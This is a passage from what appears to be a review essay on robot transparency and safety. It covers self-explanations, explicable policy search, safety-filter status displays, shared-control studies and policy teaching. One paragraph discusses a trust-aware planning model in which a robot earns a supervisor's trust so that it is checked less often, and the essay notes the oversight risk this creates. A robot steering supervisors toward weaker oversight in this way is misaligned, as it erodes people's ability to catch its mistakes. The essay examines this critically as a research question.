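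*Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020) similarly found that a robot's behaviour seemed more understandable and desirable when the robot both named an action and gave the reason for it than when it did only one. The kind of reason may also matter. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a navigating robot deviated from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed external factors and worst when it blamed its own lack of integrity. On the grid, "there is an obstacle to the north" would be an external reason, while "east had a higher value" might sound as if the robot had put its own goal first.

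If people mainly want to feel that the robot has considered them, mentioning their needs should help. Stange and Kopp (2021) tested this in *Effects of Referring to Robot vs. User Needs in Self-Explanations*, using explanations of a social robot's undesirable behaviour. Explanations that cited the user's needs generally didn't improve understanding more than ones that cited the robot's needs, and they didn't make the robot seem more likeable, trustworthy or mindful. This is some evidence against the idea that feeling disregarded was the main problem, unless people feel considered only when the robot does what they ask.

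The two robots that gave explanations may also have differed in how often they gave them and what they said. A shield with no preferences to apply changes only unsafe actions, so the robot that only gave explanations would have had fewer changes to explain. Its explanations would mostly have been about danger, while the robot with both features could also say that it was following the user's wishes. The paper doesn't report how many explanations each robot gave. It's also unclear whether the robot that only gave explanations had a shield, since the paper mentions one only for the two robots that followed preferences.

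Two more versions of the experiment would help to separate these accounts. In one, people would never state a preference, so the robot would have none to ignore. If explanations then raised the ratings, feeling disregarded would become a more likely cause of the original result. In the other, the robot would ignore the preference but explain why it couldn't follow it. If that raised the ratings, the original explanations probably failed because they left out this reason.

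### How much the ratings can show

With four robots, there are six pairs to compare on each score. The paper has 11 scores, including the overall score and the four scales of the extra questionnaire, so there are 66 possible comparisons. If the robots made no difference, about three of these would still be significant by chance. The paper doesn't mention any correction for multiple comparisons.

A simple correction for comparing six pairs of robots divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008. At that threshold, the robot with both features still scores significantly higher on overall transparency, felt safety and comfort than the robot with neither and the robot with explanations only. Its advantage over the robot that only followed preferences remains significant only for felt safety. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that following preferences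 and explaining is better than explaining alone, but much weaker evidence that explanations help when a robot already follows preferences.

The study also doesn't establish that explanations work only when the robot follows preferences. Explanations had a significant effect on overall transparency when the robot followed preferences and no significant effect when it didn't, but the two effects might not differ significantly. Each participant saw all four robots, so the researchers could have tested this directly by comparing how much explanations raised each person's ratings in the two cases.

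The overall transparency score contains an arithmetic slip that turns out to be harmless. It is

$$T=0.385\,L+0.352\,P+0.299\,E,$$

where L, P and E are the ratings for legibility, predictability and expectability. The weights should add up to 1 but come to 1.036, so a robot with the top rating of 7 on all three would score 7.25. The statistical model gave the ratings loadings of 1.000, 0.913 and 0.777. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.372, 0.339 and 0.289, so the published weights are all too large by the same factor of about 1.036. This stretches everyone's score equally and leaves the tests unchanged.

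The paper's claim that legibility contributes most to transparency is harder to justify. Such models commonly fix one loading at 1 to set the scale, which is probably where the 1.000 comes from. The loadings also describe how the ratings vary together among 26 people, and don't show which rating matters most for working safely with a robot.

The larger problem is that every measure of understanding is self-reported. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, people rated video clips and next-action sentences almost equally for helping them understand the agent (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), although the clips revealed its goal far better. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva and Schrum (2025) likewise found that people with a simulated self-driving car did not always perform best with the explanations they preferred.

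The researchers could easily have tested whether people can predict the robot's moves, because it moves on a grid. They could have paused the robot and asked which way it would move next, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. But someone who has told a robot to go north can predict that it will go north without understanding anything else about its policy, so a fair test would include cells where the shield overrides the preference. For people who share a space with a robot, Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as how often the person and the robot block each other's way.

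Researchers can also measure reliance through behaviour. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2021) gave supervisors a task of their own and measured how willing they were to work on it while a new robot ran by itself. Explaining what to expect from the robot helped counteract the effect of its unfamiliarity. This suggests that explanations alone, without preferences, can change behaviour, but looking away from a robot is appropriate only while it is working properly.

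The robot with both features and the one that only followed preferences used the same shield and the same rules for choosing actions, so the explanations raised the felt-safety ratings without making the robot any safer. This was an improvement if the participants had been too wary before, but the experiment can't show whether their added confidence was justified or was over-reliance, because nobody had to notice an error or stop the robot. The paper also goes too far in stating that greater transparency leads to greater safety, comfort and reliability, since the same changes to the robot may have raised each of these ratings separately.

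Some features of the shield would be harder to accept outside a grid. It allows only one preferred action in each state, but a nurse and a porter in the same corridor may want a hospital robot to pass on different sides. A random safe move is also an odd response to danger. Lee and colleagues had eight people meet a physical robot in scenarios with a safety risk. Five felt that it should not improvise a solution by itself, and one just wanted it to stop. The grid robot could move only up, down, left or right, so it could not choose to stop.

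## Training a robot to act as its user expects within safety limits

Users of the grid robot had to tell it what they wanted. Most people who meet a robot in a corridor never tell it anything, but they still expect it to behave in a certain way. *Explicable behaviour* is behaviour that matches those expectations. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) trains robots to behave as explicably as their safety limits allow. The robot doesn't explain anything, but people will hopefully have few questions if it does what they expect.

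### One robot, two models

The method is based on the difference between two models of the same robot. The robot's own model covers what its actions really do, what its task is and which constraints apply. The user's model is what the user believes about these things, and it may be wrong.

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that hands someone a box. The arm can put the box at spot A, close to the person, or at spot B, farther away. A cup stands near A, and there is a small risk that the arm will tip it over. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but spilled water could cause an electric shock, so the arm uses B when the cup is full. A person who can't see into the cup sees the robot put the box farther away for no apparent reason.

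Users can also be too cautious. In one of the same paper's simulations, a robot can drive along a cliff edge without slipping, but the user thinks it might fall and expects it to keep well away. A robot that only copied users' expectations would risk a spill for one user and take a pointless detour for another, so it needs limits on both danger and wasted effort.

Suppose an engineer scores three things the arm could do when the cup is full. The numbers are invented.

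| What the arm does | Match with expectation | Task reward | Chance of a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the box at A | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| Puts the box at B | 2 | 9 | 0% |
| Moves the cup, then puts the box at A | 7 | 6 | 2% |

If the engineer accepts a 5% chance of a spill and a task reward as low as 5, the arm moves the cup first, because that best matches what the user expects among the remaining options. If the task reward must be at least 7, only B remains. The minimum task reward, which is not a safety limit, can therefore affect whether the robot surprises the user.

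Hanni, Boateng and Zhang saw a similar effect with a real robot that fetched a napkin for someone at a table. A vase of water restricted its arm. The best plan in the robot's own model was to leave the napkin beside the vase, away from the user. When the researchers let it give up 15% of its best possible return, it drove closer to the user and put the napkin next to the plate. At 20%, it moved the vase out of the way first. In this version, a policy counted as safe if its return was close enough to the best possible, so a designer could not limit spills separately from delays.

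### The problem that training solves

The 2025 method separates them. It looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_u(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi)\ge d_0,\quad J_c(\pi)\le d_1,$$

where J is the expected total over a run, with later steps counting for less. The subscript u stands for the expectation score (how well each step matches what the user expects), r for the task reward and c for the safety cost. The engineer chooses d₀, the lowest acceptable task reward, and d₁, the highest acceptable cost. All three totals depend on what the robot's actions really do, not on what the user imagines they do.

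*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) introduced an earlier method, which multiplies the expectation score by a weight and adds it to the task reward. No weight would make the arm in the table move the cup first, because putting the box straight at A has both a higher expectation score and a higher task reward. A penalty for spills could change that, but the designer would then have two weights to tune. Hanni and colleagues add that a weighted sum can't guarantee the task gets done, since a high expectation score can make up for doing it badly. A limit such as a minimum task reward is also easier to set sensibly than a weight between two quantities on different scales.

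### Learning what people expect

The expectation score comes from comparisons. Gong and Zhang's software shows people two short clips of the robot and asks which one they would sooner expect. It assumes that they choose clip 1 with probability

$$P_1=\frac{e^{U_1}}{e^{U_1}+e^{U_2}},$$

where U₁ and U₂ are the total expectation scores of the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, about 88% of answers should favour clip 1. The software trains a neural network to produce scores that make people's actual answers as likely as possible, and the network can then score behaviour that nobody has judged.

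The question is about what users expect, which may differ from what they want. A nurse may expect a delivery robot to take corners tightly because the last one did, but wish it wouldn't. The new robot would still score higher for taking corners tightly, and only the safety limit would restrain it.

Gong and Zhang's original measure compares the range of things the robot might do with the range the user expects. Hanni and colleagues simplify it so that their robot aims for whatever the user thinks most likely. If someone expects a robot to pass on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%, the original measure favours a robot that mixes the two in the same proportions, while the simplified one favours a robot that always passes on the left. The simplified measure is probably better for people who share a corridor with the robot.

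In their experiments, Hanni and colleagues assumed that a good expectation score was already available and decided themselves what an imagined user would expect. They didn't ask anyone to compare clips.

### How each update keeps to the limits

The training adapts constrained policy optimisation, an established method that changes the policy in small steps and checks the limits at each one. A round of training goes like this:

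1. The robot runs its current policy, and the software estimates the expected totals for expectation, task reward and cost.
2. The software calculates how a small change to the policy network's parameters would affect each total.
3. It makes the change that should raise the expectation score most while keeping the other two totals within their limits.
4. If the policy already breaks a limit, because an earlier estimate was off, the software ignores the expectation score for that round and only tries to reduce the violation.

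In symbols, step 3 solves

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r+b_0^{\top}x\ge d_0,\quad J_c+b_1^{\top}x\le d_1,\quad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta,$$

where x is the change in the parameters, and g, b₀ and b₁ are the directions that increase the expectation score, task reward and cost fastest. The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the robot's behaviour. The last condition keeps each step small, because the predictions hold only near the current policy. If the expected cost is 2.3 and the limit is 2.5, for example, the software can choose only changes that it predicts will raise the cost by 0.2 or less.

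General-purpose solvers are impractical here because a neural network has too many parameters. Constrained policy optimisation included a fast formula for a single limit, and Hanni and colleagues derived one for two limits.

### Tests in simulation

In the first test, Hanni and colleagues compared four robots in Safety-Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks. Each robot had to reach a goal in an area with hazardous patches and boxes. The imagined user thought the boxes were fragile but didn't know the patches were dangerous.

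| Trained to maximise | What it did in the example shown |
|---|---|
| Task reward | Took the shortest path, pushing a box aside |
| Expectation score | Avoided the boxes but entered hazardous patches |
| Task reward plus twice the expectation score | Avoided the boxes but entered hazardous patches |
| Expectation score within both limits | Avoided the boxes and the patches |

On average over eight training runs, the three robots without limits also had higher safety costs. This is unsurprising, because they were not trained to avoid the hazards.

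Hanni and colleagues also report that their robot outperformed the others on both task reward and expectation score. The limits can't explain this, because a robot trained on the expectation score alone can do anything the limited robot does, so with perfect training it would score at least as well. The other three robots learned with a different algorithm, and either that algorithm did worse on this task or their training stopped too early.

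The second test is a fairer comparison, because every robot had a safety limit and learned by constrained policy optimisation. Each robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and could press two buttons on the way for extra reward. The imagined user expected it to press both. The robot with no limit on task performance pressed both, but earned little task reward because of the detour. The robot trained with the full method pressed only the nearer button. A third robot, which maximised a weighted sum instead of having a task limit, also pressed the nearer button but wandered at random on the way.

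By design, the full method matched the user's expectation less well than the version without the task limit. A user who expected the robot to press the second button would have seen it drive straight to the goal.

The limits in this test were a task reward of at least 0 and a cost of at most 2.5. If each collision adds 1 to the cost, a robot that hits something twice on every run could stay within the cost limit. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that individual runs can still be unsafe because their method limits only the average cost, and they suggest adding a shield.

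### Tests on a table, and with people

In the physical experiment, Hanni and colleagues had a UR5, a common industrial arm, help someone set a table. The user expected the arm to put a cup close to him, but a glass stood in the way. When planning only for its own task, the arm left the cup next to the glass. When it did only what the user expected, it tipped over the empty plastic bottle that the researchers had used in place of the glass. The weighted-sum version picked up the glass, set it aside and then delivered the cup. The full method gently pushed the glass aside and delivered the cup with fewer movements.

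The experiment shows that a real robot arm can carry out the plan, but the objects had preset positions and the paper reports no measurements from the experiment. Nobody asked the user whether he had expected the robot to push a glass of water across the table. Hanni and colleagues leave a study with people to future work, so there is no evidence yet that their method makes a robot easier to predict, trust appropriately or oversee.

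A little evidence supports the older weighted-sum method. Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online to train a simulated car and another 15 to judge it. The simulated car was on a slippery road when the car in front slowed down suddenly. In the training group, 12 of the 14 people who gave valid answers expected braking to work well even in sleet. The second group rated three versions of the car from 1 to 10, and 11 of them gave valid answers.

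| What the car did | Average rating | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Steered into the other lane at once (task reward only) | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Braked and stayed in its lane (expectations only) | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Braked, then steered into the other lane (weighted sum) | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The car that braked and then steered did almost as well as the best one and looked much better. The ratings differ significantly overall (p = 0.037), but the paper doesn't compare them in pairs. Judging by the spread of the ratings, this car's lead over the one that only braked could be due to chance.

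The car that only braked came dangerously close to the one in front, yet people rated it slightly higher on average than the car that steered away at once. So few people took part that this difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, it is a reason to be cautious about using ratings to judge whether a robot is safe. Participants did not have to predict what the car would do or take over from it.

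### Changing the behaviour or explaining it

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes two ways a robot can deal with a user who misunderstands it. The robot can give information that corrects the misunderstanding, or it can act as the user expects. The reasons for acting as expected are mostly practical. A co-worker with both hands full can't read a message, and a visitor who passes the robot once won't learn its rules. People can understand expected behaviour at a glance, whatever language they speak, and it doesn't interrupt them.

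Acting as the user expects can also take a lot of resources. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), 27 people played the commander of a search robot in a damaged building. They saw the robot's route on an out-of-date map and had to say whether the route was the best one. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which listed changes to the map.

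| Route | Average changes to explain | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the player expected | 0 | 16 |

The expected route had almost three times the cost of the robot's best one. Players asked for fewer explanations when they saw it, but still asked about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged this, because a right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and each explanation deducted 5. Asking therefore raised a player's expected score whenever it cut the chance of a mistake by more than about 7 percentage points.

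The result for the compromise is less favourable to Hanni and colleagues. Players asked about it roughly as often as about the robot's best route, because both looked wrong on their map. There were only 25 such cases, but they suggest that a robot gains little by partly meeting an expectation, as it does when it presses one button out of two.

Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that a robot should weigh acting as expected against explaining its own plan. Their software adds the length of the explanation to α times the extra cost of the route and picks the plan with the lowest total. With the averages in the table, the robot would take the expected route if α were below 0.13 and its own best route, with a full explanation, if α were above 0.5. Acting as expected can't always replace explaining. In one of their examples, rubble blocks the corridor that the commander expects the robot to use,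 and even the most expected route still possible needs one explanation. They add that the expected plan may also have too high a cost because of safety constraints that the user doesn't know about.

A more serious objection is that a robot that behaves as its user expects can confirm the user's mistaken beliefs about what is safe. If the arm always moves the cup and then puts the box at A, its user never learns that a full cup near A is dangerous. When that user later steers the arm by hand, or has to judge whether to stop it, they may make the mistake the robot had been avoiding.

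People may also supervise such a robot less. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, treat this as a benefit. In their model, a robot earns its supervisor's trust by first behaving as expected, even when that is less efficient. The supervisor then checks on it less often and is slower to stop it, so the robot can use efficient plans that look strange. This makes sense if the robot is right, as the model assumes. But a learned robot can be wrong, and by then its supervisor is checking on it less often without ever having understood it. Teaching people how the robot works before they supervise it at least gives them a chance to notice its mistakes.

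Expectations also differ between people. If half of the staff expect a robot to pass on the left and half on the right, pooling their answers gives both sides the same score, and the robot will surprise half of them whichever side it passes on. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests that a robot could keep several learned models of users, start with the closest one for each new user and refine it over time. The book adds that such models take a lot of effort to learn, because people have to give feedback on the robot's behaviour or spell out the whole plan they expect. Keeping several models might work for a household robot with one owner, but it doesn't help when two people with different expectations are watching at the same time.

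A safety limit sometimes forces the robot to do something unexpected. Gong and Zhang accept that a robot must sometimes override what people expect, and regard this as a necessary drawback. They add that a robot in real use would need some way of telling its user why. That is difficult with Hanni and colleagues' method, because it trains the limits into the policy. When the robot drives past the second button, it has no stored reason to give the person who expected it to stop.

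## Showing operators when a safety filter is acting

A separate safety filter, unlike a policy with safety trained into it, can report every command it changes. A designer can use these reports to show the operator when the filter is acting.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, built a display that shows the operator of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot when a safety filter is acting. They want robots like it to operate switches in substations so that workers can stay away from equipment that may be live. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, and the robot's arms copy the operator's arm movements. An error of a few centimetres could make the tool on the robot's wrist touch the wrong switch, so the filter checks every command before the robot carries it out.

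### The switching robot and its panel

Before work starts, the software uses the robot's head camera to model the two switches and the walls as boxes. The operator selects a target switch, and the software removes it from the list of things to avoid. About 50 times a second, the filter predicts whether the next command would bring the tool within 5 cm of the other switch or a wall, or let it approach that limit too fast. It changes only the commands that fail this check. If the tool has reached the limit and the operator keeps pushing, the arm returns to its starting position and stays there until the operator recalibrates and restarts it.

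A panel in the headset shows the camera image, the selected target, the nearest object to avoid and its estimated distance. It also shows one of six states.

| State on the panel | What is happening |
|---|---|
| Paused | The arms are not following the operator |
| Following unchanged | The robot carries out the operator's commands as given |
| Environment-filtered | The filter is changing commands to keep the tool away from an object |
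| Native-limited | The command exceeds the arm's own speed or joint limits |
| Returning | The arm is going back to its starting position |
| Waiting | The software has no acceptable command to send, so the arm holds still |

The commands come from a person, not a learned policy. The display problem is similar, because this kind of filter could check a policy's commands in the same way. But this operator knows what they asked for and can notice when the robot does something else. The supervisor of a learned robot never sees the action the policy proposed, so their display should probably show it along with the filter's state.

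Liu and colleagues tested the robot on two wall-mounted switches with the power off. An operator made 12 attempts, six from each of two standing positions. In each attempt, the operator first tried to operate the target switch, then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other one. The robot operated the target in 10 attempts and never touched the wrong switch. In both failures, the operator had changed the target and the tool could not reach the new one.

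The filter altered 8.45% of eligible commands when the tool started from the first position and 26.78% when it started from the second, probably because the second position was only 12.3 cm from the switch the tool had to avoid, compared with 28.5 cm for the first. These figures don't measure how often the filter would alter commands during ordinary work, because the operator was trying to trigger it. From the first position, the filter made no changes to avoid objects until after the tool had come closest to its target.

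### What a status conveys and what it leaves out

A status display notifies the operator immediately, while the construction robot's spoken answers come only after a question. When an operator's arm movement has no effect, the display shows at a glance whether a limit or a possible fault is responsible. An explanation takes longer to follow, but it can include why the limit applies and what would lift it.

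Liu and colleagues' panel shows the nearest object and its distance, which is part of the reason the filter is acting. It doesn't show how much the filter changed the command or in which direction. The panel's greatest weakness in the 12 attempts was the "waiting" state. The arm held still 158 times because the software had no acceptable command. Of those holds, 148 lasted at most two control cycles, or about 40 milliseconds, which an operator would hardly notice, but one lasted 61 seconds. In that case, the tool had moved past the edge of a box in the model, where the software could no longer calculate a valid limit. Since the arm didn't move, nothing in the calculation changed, and the hold ended only when the operator requested a manual return.

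The message "waiting" covers both pauses that clear by themselves, when the operator needs to do nothing, and pauses that never clear, when the operator needs to intervene. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that holds have no timeout or automatic recovery. A timeout could also trigger a different message, such as "cannot continue, request a return", which would be more useful than a full account of the geometry.

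"Following unchanged" can mislead in a more dangerous way, because it means only that the command passes the filter's checks, not that it is safe. On the real robot, the filter checks only the tool, so the panel could show this state while an elbow was about to hit something. If the operator has selected the wrong switch as the target, the filter will let the tool reach it and protect the right one instead. The panel shows which switch is selected, but the operator has to check that it is the right one. The distance on the panel also comes from a model that the software builds once and doesn't update during the work.

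Nobody has tested how the panel affects users. Every trial included it, and Liu and colleagues do not report measuring whether the operator understood the states or reacted to them in time.

### Feeling safe and in control

Studies of shared control, in which a person and software steer a robot together, have asked more people how a filter feels to use. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) had 66 people steer a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick, both with and without a controller that changed their commands as little as possible to prevent collisions. About half used the controller first. Each person practised for two minutes before each run, then drove to a series of goals as quickly as they could.

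With the controller, no participants collided and they finished faster, even though the unassisted times included only collision-free stretches. All six workload ratings improved, five of them at p < 0.001 and the sense of being rushed at p < 0.05. Participants also felt safer and more in control (both p < 0.001).

The study measured trust and control with only one statement each, "I felt safe avoiding obstacles" for trust and "the agent accurately followed my actions" for control. People agreed more with the second statement when software was changing their actions. Perhaps the unassisted robot seemed to follow their actions less accurately because it had momentum and restarted from an earlier point after each crash. Whatever the reason, people's feeling of control didn't show that they knew when the software was intervening. A filter that corrects people too gently for them to notice may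 need a status display more than a clumsy filter does.

Participants may also have come to rely on the controller. Those who started with it were slower when they later drove without it, and one wrote that they chose shorter, more aggressive routes with assistance. Such routes are sensible in a simulation where the software has the exact position of every obstacle, but they would be dangerous with a camera that sometimes fails to detect one.

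In another study, how safe people felt had little to do with the number of collisions. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025), 26 novices used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot to a target. They did 20 trials without help, 20 with an older kind of assistant that guessed their goal and pushed the robot away from obstacles, and 20 with a new assistant.

| Control | Trials ending in a collision | Felt safety |
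|---|---|---|
| User alone | 5.4% | Higher than with the older assistance (p = 0.0019) |
| Older assistance | 5.8% | Lowest |
| New assistance | 0.0% | Higher than with the older assistance (p = 0.0006) |

The older assistance led to about two more collisions in 520 trials than no assistance, yet people felt much less safe with it. Song and colleagues attribute this to participants being unable to anticipate what it would do. Participants described it as "too aggressive", and some stopped to work out its behaviour. The new assistant had no collisions, but the paper reports no significant difference between how safe people felt with it and how safe they felt steering alone. People's sense of safety seems to have depended more on whether the robot did what they expected than on how often it collided.

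Operators' ratings can also agree with collision results. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), operators rated assistance with a built-in safety limit higher for control, help and safety than two other kinds of assistance. Those other two also led to more collisions than the same set-ups without shared autonomy.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) studied a system closer to a learned robot, because they trained their filter by reinforcement learning. They split 83 participants into three groups, who drove in a realistic racing simulator. One group had a filter that blended small corrections into the driver's steering and pedals. The second had a filter that did nothing until the last moment and then took over completely, and the third had no filter. In both filtered groups, arrows on the screen showed each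 correction as it happened. The direction of the arrows showed whether the filter was steering further left or right, or braking more or less, than the driver, and their length showed by how much.

Drivers felt more in control with the gentle filter than with the last-moment filter, although it was active more often (30.3% of the time against 19.7%). Its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the paper's scale). The share of altered commands, which Liu and colleagues report for their humanoid, is therefore a poor guide to how intrusive a filter feels.

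Drivers rated the last-moment filter as significantly less predictable than having no filter. Drivers without a filter also rated an assistant, because the researchers had told everyone that they might be getting help. The arrows evidently didn't make abrupt corrections predictable, which is unsurprising because they appeared only once a correction had begun. Oh and colleagues suggest adding a warning before the filter acts. This would give drivers a chance to correct themselves, but the warning could also appear for many dangers they were about to avoid anyway.

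### A limit the operator can feel

Touch can provide that warning without taking up space on a screen. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, describe a drone that an operator flies with a motorised stylus. A filter calculates the closest safe command but doesn't send it to the drone. Instead, the stylus pushes against the operator's hand with a force

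$$F=k_f\,(u_{\text{safe}}-u_{\text{operator}}),$$

where the two u's are the accelerations that the filter and the operator would choose, and k_f sets the overall strength. The operator feels no force if the two agree, and can push through any force they do feel. The filter never overrides them.

Two other numbers determine when the force begins and how it grows. If the drone flies straight at a wall at speed v, with a margin h left before the safety distance, the filter wants it to brake at k₂v − k₁h or harder. Take k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2 and a speed of 1 m/s. An operator who holds that speed feels nothing until the margin shrinks to 2 m, and at 1 m the force corresponds to braking at 1 m/s². With k₂ = 3, the force starts at 3 m and is twice as strong at 1 m. Few operators could choose these numbers directly, so the software learns them from corrections:

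1. The operator flies once with standard settings while the software records the flight.
2. The operator watches the video and feels the recorded forces again, turning the strength up or down at a few moments. The direction stays the same.
3. The software fills in the strengths between those moments, returning to the original ones where the operator changed nothing nearby.
4. It adjusts k₁ and k₂ for each kind of object until the calculated forces fit the requested ones as well as possible.

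In a simulated flight, learning separate settings for each kind of object reduced the average mismatch with the requested forces from 0.82 to 0.69, or about 17%. This is a modest gain, especially as Zhang and Tron measured it on the same 358 moments they had used for learning. With two numbers per kind of object, the settings can't reproduce every change an operator makes from moment to moment. Zhang and Tron also flew a real drone after an operator had asked for more force near one obstacle, less near another and none near a third, and the forces changed as requested.

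That third request is risky because the force is the only protection in this design, so an operator who mutes it for an obstacle can fly into that obstacle without warning. An operator who feels no force also can't tell whether the way is clear or someone has turned the signal off. The software learns how strong a force the operator wants, which may not be strong enough to prevent a collision. Zhang and Tron ran no user study, so it is unknown whether personal settings help people fly more safely or just annoy them less.

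### Coloured squares on a warehouse floor

People can also ignore a signal they understand. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues (2023) had 20 people share a mock warehouse with a small flying robot. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset that overlaid a grid of 1.5 m squares on the floor. Blue squares belonged to the person, red ones to the robot and yellow ones to nobody. Participants had to collect toy blocks from eight bins and assemble them. To reach a bin, they selected it in the headset and waited for a blue path. The instructions explained what each colour meant and told participants to walk only on blue, but did not explain why a particular square had its colour.

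Half of the participants worked on the floor at the same time as the robot, and half took turns with it. When a participant reached the fourth bin, the researchers made the path back disappear, leaving only a strip of blue along the far edge. The path came back after 60 seconds, but nobody had told the participants that it would.

Five of the 20 participants deliberately walked back across the red and yellow squares, three from the turn-taking group and two from the other. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. One of the five thought there had been "a glitch so I broke the rule". Another knew they were faster than the robot and expected to be gone before it arrived, and a third said, "I can see that it's safe". Others looked for ways to avoid crossing. Eleven of the 20 grew impatient or assumed a malfunction and tried the "Home" button, seven thought about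 requesting another bin to get a new path, and two considered walking around the outside of the grid.

When asked later why the path had disappeared, nine people thought the robot was claiming the space and seven suspected a software problem. These beliefs did not significantly predict who crossed. Everyone said they had felt safe. Their ratings averaged 4.7 out of 5, with the same spread in both groups, although those who shared the floor were closer to the robot on average (3.7 m against 4.4 m).

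Chang and colleagues interpret the crossings as evidence of over-trust, which is only partly right. The people who crossed trusted the robot to keep behaving as it had, but they distrusted the colours. In the turn-taking group, the robot was hovering at its base when the trap began, so "I can see that it's safe" was a reasonable thing to say. But the same reasoning would fail if a red square marked a danger that the person couldn't see. When a display turns red for no apparent reason, people learn that red doesn't mean much.

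Four participants wanted a timer showing how long they would have to wait, and eleven wanted to know more about the robot's intentions, priorities or plans. A timer would still only show the robot's status, but it might have stopped people from concluding that the software had failed. The humanoid's longest hold lasted almost exactly as long as this trap, and its panel had no timer either. A fuller explanation might work less well. Chang and colleagues point out that people who knew the robot's plans might keep to the blue squares, or might feel better qualified to decide for themselves where to walk. Their experiment can't show which is more likely, because everyone saw the same colours and nobody was given a reason.

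### Changing only the display

To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to change the display while keeping the robot's behaviour the same, which most of these studies did not do.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What people saw or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Standing position and target switch | The same panel throughout |
| Chaubey and colleagues | Controller on or off | The robot's motion |
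| Song and colleagues | Kind of assistance, or none | The robot's motion |
| Oh and colleagues | Kind of filter, or none | The same style of arrows for both filters |
| Zhang and Tron | Strength of the force, with no user study | A push against the hand |
| Chang and colleagues | Sharing the floor or taking turns | The same coloured squares |
| Belsare and colleagues | The display | Pictures, speech or neither |

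The exception is *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm that helped them pick things up. The software predicts which object the person wants and blends its own motion with theirs, taking more control as its confidence rises. If the prediction is wrong, the arm drifts towards the wrong object and the person has to steer against it.

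Everyone tried the arm without help, with help but no display, and with help and each of four displays. One display drew a box around the object the software had guessed. A more detailed one drew a box around every candidate and showed a confidence score for each. A spoken version named the guessed object whenever the guess changed, and a more detailed spoken version gave the scores of all candidates above 40%. Every version with help used the same controller.

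With a display, the software's guess matched the person's goal significantly better, and people made fewer corrections. The software hadn't changed, so people must have steered differently once they could see or hear its guess. Showing all the candidate goals didn't consistently improve the match or trust any further.

People's preferences depended on the task. When they put groceries on a shelf, 13 of the 25 liked the rich visual display best and 6 the simple one. When they sorted recycling from a more cluttered table, 12 preferred the simple visual display and only 4 the rich one. An electrical room with rows of similar switches is probably more like the recycling task, which is a reason to keep a panel such as Liu and colleagues' short.

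A second study, *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), is consistent with this result, though it did not test a display separately. When the goal changed partway through a task, ordinary assistance failed to reduce disagreement between person and robot, and in one scenario it did worse than no assistance. The paper suggests that assistance without effective communication can add to misunderstandings.

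Belsare and colleagues' display, though, shows the robot's estimate of where it is going, not which actions the safety filter is blocking. The missing experiment would compare how operators respond to the same safety filter with and without a status panel. Some holds would clear by themselves and others would need a manual return. The researchers would measure how quickly operators requested a return when one was needed, and how often they requested one when they only needed to wait.

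## Teaching people a robot's policy before they supervise it

A status panel can show an operator that a filter is acting, but the operator has to know how the robot normally behaves to judge whether the filter should be acting. People can learn this from examples before they start work. Besides showing correct examples, schoolteachers have pupils explain their reasoning and find the mistakes in wrong solutions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis that became public in August 2026, tries both techniques on people learning to predict what a robot will do.

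### Working out a robot's priorities from examples

The method assumes that people work backwards from what a robot does to what it gains or loses by doing it. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and produces the behaviour. The reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as taking a step, crossing mud or recharging. People know the features but must work out the weights.

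Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, give the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud. It first takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so a viewer can infer that mud is at least as bad as two steps. Then it meets two patches, which would take four extra steps to avoid, and drives through. The viewer can now infer that the penalty for mud is equal to between two and four steps. (The numbers work only if the robot has to cross just one of the two patches, since it would lose 6 points by crossing both.)

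Each comparison between the path the robot took and another path it could have taken gives a condition on the weights:

$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{taken}}-\mu_{\text{other}})\ge 0,$$

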